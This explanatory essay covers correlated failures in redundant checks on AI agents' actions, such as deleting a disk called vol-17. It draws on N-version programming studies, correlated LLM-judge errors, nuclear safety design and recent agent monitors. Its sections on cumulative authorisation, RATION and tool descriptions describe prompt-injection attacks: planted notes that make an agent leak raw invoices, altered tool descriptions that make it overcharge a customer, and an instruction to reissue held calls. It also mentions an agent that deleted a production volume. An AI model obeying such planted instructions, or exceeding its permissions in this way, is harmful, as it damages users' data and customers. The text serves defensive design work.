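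Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one programmer, when testing whether three points lie on a line, overlooked one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson thought programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of the problem were harder than others. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct.

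A specification can also cause shared failures directly. Suppose separate teams write the gate and the approval service from the same document, which defines a disk as "in use" only when a running server is attached to it. Both programs will then treat the disk of a stopped production database as free.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom exercise with too little testing, and that UCLA's own experiments, which used a stricter method, had produced different results.

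In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than any published from the UCLA experiments. They also pointed out that UCLA had counted identical faults in the programs' text and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Faults that look unrelated can still make two programs fail together. Finally, a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

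The last point is the most persuasive, because that group used a method close to the one the critics recommended. The critics were right that students had written small programs, but so had the participants in UCLA's experiments. In 2005 Lyu, one of the original critics, still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic, writing with Cai and Vouk in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

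Both sides could agree that voting helped. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs failed in about 0.004% of cases, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. They objected to calculating a system's reliability as though its programs failed independently, especially where lives depend on the answer.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if nobody copies anybody. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers chosen at random then both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

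E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value we would get if the checks failed independently. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens.

Their example uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. They do so in 26%, because the same condition affects both coins.

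The effect is much larger when failures are rare. Suppose 99 in 100 dangerous requests are easy to catch, and each check misses 0.5% of them. The remaining one is hard, perhaps because the database has stopped and the label is wrong, and each check misses it half the time. Each check then misses just under 1% of requests overall, but both miss about one request in 400. That is about 25 times the rate expected if the checks failed independently, even though they share no code, account or data.

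Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many voting programs it would take to bring the failure rate below one in a billion if each program failed in two cases out of 10,000. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but 17 would be needed if difficulty varied across inputs in a way they considered reasonable. They had to assume this distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one. They also doubted that a single correlation number could capture how shared failures vary with the input. The beta-factor model uses such a number, so its answers are best treated as rough.

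If most programmers get an input wrong, adding voters makes the result worse. With θ(x) = 0.6, one program fails 60% of the time and a majority of three fails about 65% of the time. Any one of the checks on vol-17 can refuse a request without a majority. Three checks that each miss a bad request 60% of the time would all miss it 22% of the time. Adding checks therefore still helps on hard cases, although each one also stops some legitimate work.

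Testing and debugging make each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. If the company corrects the gate and the approval service using the same list of dangerous requests, both will catch everything on the list, but if one still misses a request, the other is more likely to miss it too. Each service should have some tests that the other service's team has never seen.

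### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Language models can write many versions of a program cheaply, which has revived interest in N-version programming. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, and asked each for a version in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

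At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 were pairs in which both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of those came from different coding tools. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs wrongly calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

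Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-program average, and any group with two better members outvotes it. Near the 95th percentile, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed one program's unusual mistakes but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

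Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same on a wider range of work, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and that share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

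### A second model as the checker

Many companies would find it easier to have a second language model review the agent's request than to build another source of facts. The second model's value depends on how often it is wrong when the agent is wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are now old, but if that trend has continued, today's best models may share even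 more of their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. The graders scored weaker models too highly because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. If the agent misidentifies vol-17 as a staging disk and the reviewing model would make the same mistake, the review will not catch it.

Other researchers have calculated how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

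n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for products in online shops. Its 21 judging configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, so they were worth about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that nine judges from seven families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten was worth about 3.5, and found that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

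A company with one agent and one reviewing model can use the same kind of figure. If each misses a fraction p of dangerous requests and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checks each fail on 1% of requests (p = 0.01), and their failures have SynthAVE's correlation of 0.34 between families, both fail on about one request in 290. This figure is only an illustration, since labelling products is very different from judging deletions. Still, a company that assumed the checks fail independently, and so counted on one in 10,000, could be badly wrong.

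Results are mixed on whether a panel is better than its best member. SynthAVE's panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote probably does badly when many weaker models share a misconception and outnumber a few strong ones.

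At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of those legal questions. A majority vote discards correct answers that are outvoted, whereas the highest-tier rule can use them but causes more needless delays.

Checking how confident models are is not a reliable way to spot the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and when models from both companies gave the same wrong answer, they usually gave it with confidence. The sample is too small to show how common these confident shared errors are.

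Like a second approver, a second model is most useful when it has different evidence, such as the database service's list. But a few lines of code can check vol-17 against that list more reliably than any model. The reviewing model is better suited to questions that code can't settle, such as whether a deletion makes sense for the task. It should be able to stop a request but never to release one.

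### Unique signals in nuclear weapons

The engineers who design safety devices for US nuclear weapons have worked for decades on failures that defeat several devices at once. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell. The accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the firing signal from reaching the explosives. Devices that respond to a fall can't easily distinguish an accidental drop from a deliberate one, so one accident can activate several of them.

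The later approach starts from the causes of failure. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the weapons' non-nuclear parts, describes using several safety features with "independent failure causes", arranged so that they depend on as few assumptions as possible about the accident. A tutorial by Brewer, a Sandia engineer, names three principles:

- *Isolation.* Barriers keep electrical energy away from the parts that could cause a detonation.
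- *Incompatibility.* The barriers open only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce.
- *Inoperability.* In a severe accident such as a fire, an essential part stops working before the barriers fail.

The switches in the barrier are called stronglinks. Sandia Lab News (2013) describes a missile warhead with two of them. Each stronglink receives a unique signal that opens a shutter inside the weapon. One shutter is electrical and the other magnetic, so an accident that defeats one doesn't necessarily defeat the other. A separate device closes its circuits only if the missile accelerates as it should during launch. In Sandia's general scheme, one unique signal represents people's intention to use the weapon and the other its trajectory, so the signals also have different origins.

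Hoover explained in *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* (1992) that the signal must communicate intent unambiguously and be highly unlikely to arise by accident, even in conditions the designers could not define precisely. An ordinary "on" voltage would not meet these requirements because a damaged cable could supply it.

The same principles apply to deletions. An approval field set to `true` resembles the ordinary voltage because a default value or a careless copy can produce it, whereas no accident will produce a valid signature on the digest of this request. Keeping the provider's credential away from the agent is a form of isolation. The company can provide inoperability by giving the gate a credential that expires after a few minutes unless a working gate renews it, so a gate that crashes or loses contact can soon no longer delete anything. The database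 service's list and the provider's record of writes resemble the electrical and magnetic shutters because different events make them wrong.

A unique signal protects against accidents, but anyone who knows the signal can send it on purpose. Unlike a bound approval, a secret pattern that always means "delete" would therefore protect vol-17 only until an agent came across it, as the PocketOS agent came across its token.

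### When more protection reduces safety

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, and each has an equivalent in the protection of vol-17.

An added safeguard can create a new common-cause failure. Suppose the company installs a program to monitor the gate and the approval service, and gives it administrator rights on both. Anyone who takes control of the program then controls both services, just as they would with the shared administrator account.

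People also take less care when they think somebody else is checking. Suppose an engineer working alone catches 90 out of 100 mistaken deletions. If the company adds a second engineer and both become less careful, so that each catches only 68, about ten mistakes still get through, the same number as with one engineer, even if the two engineers' errors are independent.

The last reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Suppose the operations agents make 1,000 dangerous requests a year and a single check misses ten. The company adds a second check and, believing that only one dangerous request in 10,000 will now get through, lets the agents make ten times as many. It expects one wrong deletion a year. If the checks share a tenth of their misses, it will get about 11, slightly more than the ten it had with one check.

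Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested Sagan's three reasons by simulating a simplified security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of them, including common-cause failure. A simulation can show that a mechanism would have the claimed effect under given assumptions, but not how strong that effect is among real guards or engineers.

Voting reduced failures in both Knight and Leveson's data and Ron and colleagues', even though the programs shared mistakes. This is evidence against a general argument for fewer layers. But it counts only against the first of Sagan's reasons, because adding a program doesn't make the others less careful, as adding a person can.

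A new check in the gate needs only the power to refuse, unlike a new guard, who could also open the door for a thief. If the check has no credential for deleting disks and no authority over the other checks, taking control of it doesn't help an attacker delete vol-17. It can still stop legitimate work when it breaks. The monitoring program would be much safer if both services sent it copies of their logs and it had no rights on either service.

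To counter carelessness, the company can ask each approver a separate question, such as whether anybody still needs the storage or what data the disk holds, so that neither can assume the other has answered it. It can also mix a few deliberately mistaken deletion requests for test volumes into the queue and count how many each person catches. Overcompensation is harder to prevent, because companies often add the check in order to give agents more work. The company can at least keep the number of deletions at its old level until it has measured how many mistakes get past both checks.

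## Harm that correctly working checks still allow

The data can still disappear even if the company has removed every shared cause of failure it can find and every check on vol-17 works as designed. The company also lets the agent delete old backups to save storage, and the gate rates each deletion as routine because nobody usually misses a single old backup. After ten such deletions no backup is left, and the next disk fault destroys the database, even though the agent never asked to delete vol-17.

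### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use the term "cumulative authorisation failure" for cases where an action that is acceptable by itself completes something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. It has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Even an approval bound to this exact file and recipient would not help, because the action is wrong due to where the file's contents came from, and the request doesn't show that.

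Their remedy is a monitor that records what the agent's tools actually did and tracks everything that went into each file, directly or through earlier files. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor checks this history against the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the record is missing, "unknown".

The team tested whether this information helps people. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

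| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

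Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts in any form. The combined statement lowered harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so the statement may have been no better than the log. When the harm depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each display. People who rarely see a harmful request would probably do worse than these volunteers.

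Without human involvement, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violating requests (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When Hossain and colleagues set it to block both flagged and "unknown" requests, unauthorised effects fell from 52 to six in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to seven with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 ordinary tasks. Both agents used small models and the attacks came from a fixed set, so a determined attacker might do better.

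The monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations with the record of earlier steps, but only 16 without it. When part of the record was missing, it caught 51, and agents completed only 76.7% of ordinary tasks because the gate blocked so many unknowns. A company should expect results closer to these if its agents use outside services that report little about what they do.

### Limits on running totals

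A simpler defence is to count the agent's actions. *RATION* gives the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but the restarts together keep the service offline.

If the user's request sets a hard limit, such as three emails, RATION blocks any call that would exceed it. RATION also uses past runs of similar tasks to set behavioural thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within.

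At a behavioural threshold, RATION holds the call and tells the agent to reread the user's request. It also raises the threshold by half, so that it does not keep interrupting at the same level of activity. The agent may then propose the same call again. If the first threshold is T, then after k interventions it is

T × 1.5ᵏ.

With a threshold of ten calls, RATION holds the eleventh. An agent that persists can make more than 100 calls after six interventions and more than 1,000 after 12. The threshold therefore does not limit the total damage, but it does give the agent repeated chances to reconsider, which help only if the agent uses them.

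One attack in RATION's tests told the agent to reissue any call that a checkpoint held. It succeeded in 0.6% of runs with the defence, but it seldom succeeded even without one (9.0% of runs).

Hard totals stopped more attacks in the tests than behavioural thresholds did. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks with planted instructions, limits on single calls cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding hard totals cut it to 9.1%. Adding a list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding behavioural thresholds reduced it to 1.4%. With the thresholds in place, agents completed 63.3% of ordinary tasks instead of 70.0%, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference. On a second set of tasks, about telecom customers, the thresholds stopped no further attacks.

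For deletions and payments, the company should keep the limit fixed and let only a person raise it. The limit also has to apply across agents and tasks. RATION starts a new count with each task, so an agent that runs 50 tasks gets 50 allowances. A rule that vol-17 must always have at least three recent backups, whichever agent or task tries to delete one, would have saved the backups. The storage service should count the backups and delete one in a single indivisible step, because otherwise two agents could each delete a backup when only one is spare.

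### Policies that remember earlier steps

Counting would not have stopped the agent from sending the file to the auditor, because it sent only one. Tether, the monitor that blocked an upload after tracking confidential data into a report, handles such cases by keeping a label on every file. When a command copies a file, the copy gets the original's label, however long the chain of copies. A file made from several others gets a label at least as strict as the strictest of theirs. Sistla and colleagues point out that monitors without such labels have to reconstruct the data's path from a log over a fixed number of steps, so a longer chain of copies can go undetected.

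Tether also keeps a label for the agent itself, which becomes stricter when the agent reads sensitive or untrusted data. One of its rules then blocks any attempt to gain administrator rights. A company could use the same idea for vol-17 and require a person's approval for any deletion once the agent has read text from outside. Broad rules of this sort can stop agents from doing ordinary work. Under the FIDES policy, agents finished only a third of their ordinary tasks, so the rule is best kept for the top tier.

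In the auditor example, labels are less precise than the user's instruction. If a script reads the invoices and writes only their total, Tether treats the result as a copy of the invoices, because it tracks which files the script opened, not what it computed. Tether would therefore block the summary the user wanted as well as the raw rows. To avoid this, the company needs a trusted program that calculates the totals and has the authority to give them a less strict label. None of Tether's published actions lowers the agent's own label either, so an agent that runs for days will gradually lose permissions unless it starts afresh.

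### Approvers who stop reading

Monitors often refer uncertain cases to a person. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask people to approve individual actions as the agent works. They rate this as strong protection but a heavy burden. One request to rewrite a login module can produce dozens of prompts, and users become "OK-button machines". Many users avoid the prompts by clicking "always allow". This widens the agent's permissions, and no product in the survey had a principled way to narrow them again.

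The protection is strong only if people read the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high acceptance rate is by itself weak evidence that users don't read them. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read some of what they are shown, though they may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste.

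Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's reviewing model, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product that did better, so the gap may be smaller among engineers guarding a real database. These caveats do less to explain why refusals declined over a session.

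If a gate shows people a fraction s of the dangerous actions and they recognise a fraction r of those, they catch s × r of all dangerous actions. Asking about every action raises s to 1 but lowers r. At the study's rates, tired reviewers who see every dangerous action catch 5% of them. Fresh reviewers would catch about as many if they saw only 30% of the dangerous actions, and about 15% if they saw 90%. Even 15% is low, so the prompt also has to contain the right facts, such as the database service's response about vol-17.

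A model can reduce the number of prompts, but it misses some actions. Anthropic tested auto mode's two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

| Review | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| A quick filter | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| The filter, then closer reasoning about whatever it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

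The second stage removes about 810 needless stops in 10,000 actions, but it more than doubles the share of missed actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. "Clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

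The second row is better for routine coding, but the first is better for deleting disks, where a needless stop causes only a delay. Neither stage reads the results of the agent's tool calls. This protects the reviewing model from planted instructions, but it also means the model would not see a database list the agent had retrieved. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. They are more likely to do that well if the gate has handled the other prompts for them.

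### Emergency overrides

Some actions, such as cancelling a stolen key, cannot wait for a second approver, and a faulty rule sometimes blocks the repair of a failed server. If the company provides no official way to bypass the checks in these cases, staff will probably keep an unofficial one, such as a shared administrator password.

Deleting vol-17 to save storage is never such an emergency. For actions that are, the UT Austin lecture's conditions of stronger identity checks, logging and later review could work like this:

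- *Identity.* A named engineer starts the override with a key on their own device. Agents and shared accounts cannot start it. It must work without the policy service, which may be the part that has failed.
- *Scope.* The override skips one check for one action and expires within, say, 30 minutes. It might replace the second approver, but the gate would still ask the database service about the disk. If one key could skip both the gate and the approval service, that key would be a cut set of size one.
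- *Logging.* The system records the request, the skipped check and the engineer's reason in a log that the engineer cannot edit. It also alerts the rest of the team immediately, so that they can stop a thief who has the key.
- *Review.* On the next working day, somebody who was not involved decides whether the override was necessary and whether a rule needs correcting.

Suppose the gate refuses ten legitimate deletions a week. An override takes a minute and correcting the rule takes a day, so each engineer sensibly chooses the override. After a month the team has seen 40 harmless alerts, so nobody looks closely at the next one, which is about vol-17.

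Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. These are developers' personal settings rather than emergency procedures, but the temptation to bypass checks is the same.

The company should group overrides by cause and treat a repeated cause as a fault in the policy. It should let every override through and bring the review forward to the same day once the number rises. This is safer than a fixed monthly quota, which could run out during a real emergency. After the review, permission should return to normal automatically.

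### Facts that no rule mentions

Now suppose the production database really has moved off vol-17. The database service confirms it, the provider has recorded no writes for months, and two engineers approve the deletion. Nothing changes between these checks and the deletion. But last year a lawyer asked an employee, who has since left, to keep an old export on that disk for a court case. No rule covers court cases, and the export doesn't appear in any record the checks use. The company therefore destroys evidence even though every check worked correctly.

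Another gate with the same policy would also allow the deletion. A new check helps only if it uses the missing information, such as the legal department's list of records to preserve. Someone has to notice that this information is missing before they can add such a check.

Such gaps are hard to avoid. Wang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model wrote safety rules for agents but missed nearly 30% of the necessary ones. Sistla and colleagues needed 24 rules and many lists of exceptions for their coding benchmarks. They note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took around five years of work.

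They also proved seven properties of their policy, including that secret data never leaves the local network. A proof like this can show that the rules fail to achieve a stated aim, but people still have to think of the aim. Rules about files and networks cannot cover some kinds of harm. Of the recorded runs that Sistla and colleagues examined on this point, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by reading their content.

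### When the trusted base is compromised

RATION assumes that tool descriptions are genuine, but attackers altered them in some of its tests. In the telecom tests, a program improved its attacks over many attempts until up to 15.7% succeeded, and every success involved an altered description. In one successful attack, the attacker added a false rule to a billing tool's description, telling the agent to round the amount up to the next ten dollars. The agent looked up the right customer, received a bill of $75.89 and told the customer it was $80.00.

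The tool call was legitimate, so another gate that checked tool calls would also have allowed it. The remedy was to protect the descriptions, which everything else relied on. Restoring the genuine descriptions before each run cut the attack's success rate to 1.2%, even after the attacker had adapted.

For vol-17, the equivalent is an attacker who takes over the company's main account at the cloud provider and deletes the disk directly, without going through any of the company's gates.

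### Limiting the damage

Since some harmful actions will get through, the company also needs protections that don't depend on recognising them.

**Recoverable backups.** The company can copy vol-17 every hour to an account with a different provider, using a credential that can add copies but cannot change or delete them. PocketOS's backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. If the latest copy works, the company loses at most about an hour of data, so it should regularly restore a copy to an empty server and check the contents. It also has to keep some older copies, because if an agent slowly corrupts a table and nobody notices for eight days, a week of backups contains only damaged data.

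With delayed deletion, the provider disconnects the disk at once but erases it only after a fixed period. Any program that still needs the disk fails immediately, while the disk is still easy to reconnect. The period has to be longer than people take to notice that the disk is missing. Forty-eight hours is enough for a busy database, but a disk used by a quarterly report would need more than three months, and nobody may open the lawyer's export until the trial. Erasing the disk early should be a separate serious action that requires a credential neither the agent nor the gate has. Otherwise, an attacker could request the deletion and then request early erasure.

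**Spending caps.** A bank can refuse an agent's payments above a daily total. If the cap is c dollars a day and somebody reviews the account every n days, the loss between reviews is at most

c × n.

A spending cap of $500 a day with a weekly review limits the loss to $3,500, whatever made the agent pay. The bank has to enforce the cap, because an attacker who controls the gate could ignore a cap enforced only by the gate. A warning email at $500 limits the loss only if somebody acts on it. The provider can cap deletions in the same way. If the limit is five volumes a day, an agent using a faulty filter that matches 340 volumes can delete only five that day before the provider refuses the rest.

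| What goes wrong | Another gate with the same policy | Separate backups | Delayed deletion | Caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vol-17 holds records that no rule mentions | No help | Restore them, if the company still has a copy | Helps if somebody notices in time | No help with a single disk |
| An attacker controls the gate and the approval service | No help | Restore the data | Gives people time to cancel | Limit the loss |
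| An attacker controls the company's account at the provider | No help | Restore the data from the other provider | Fails if the account can shorten the delay | Fail if the account can raise them |
| The agent sends raw invoices to an outsider | No help | No help | No help | No help |

The last row is different because nobody can recall data that an outsider has read. The company can limit that loss only beforehand, by restricting what the agent can access. If an agent's job is to send totals to an auditor, a separate program can calculate them, so the agent never needs access to the invoices.
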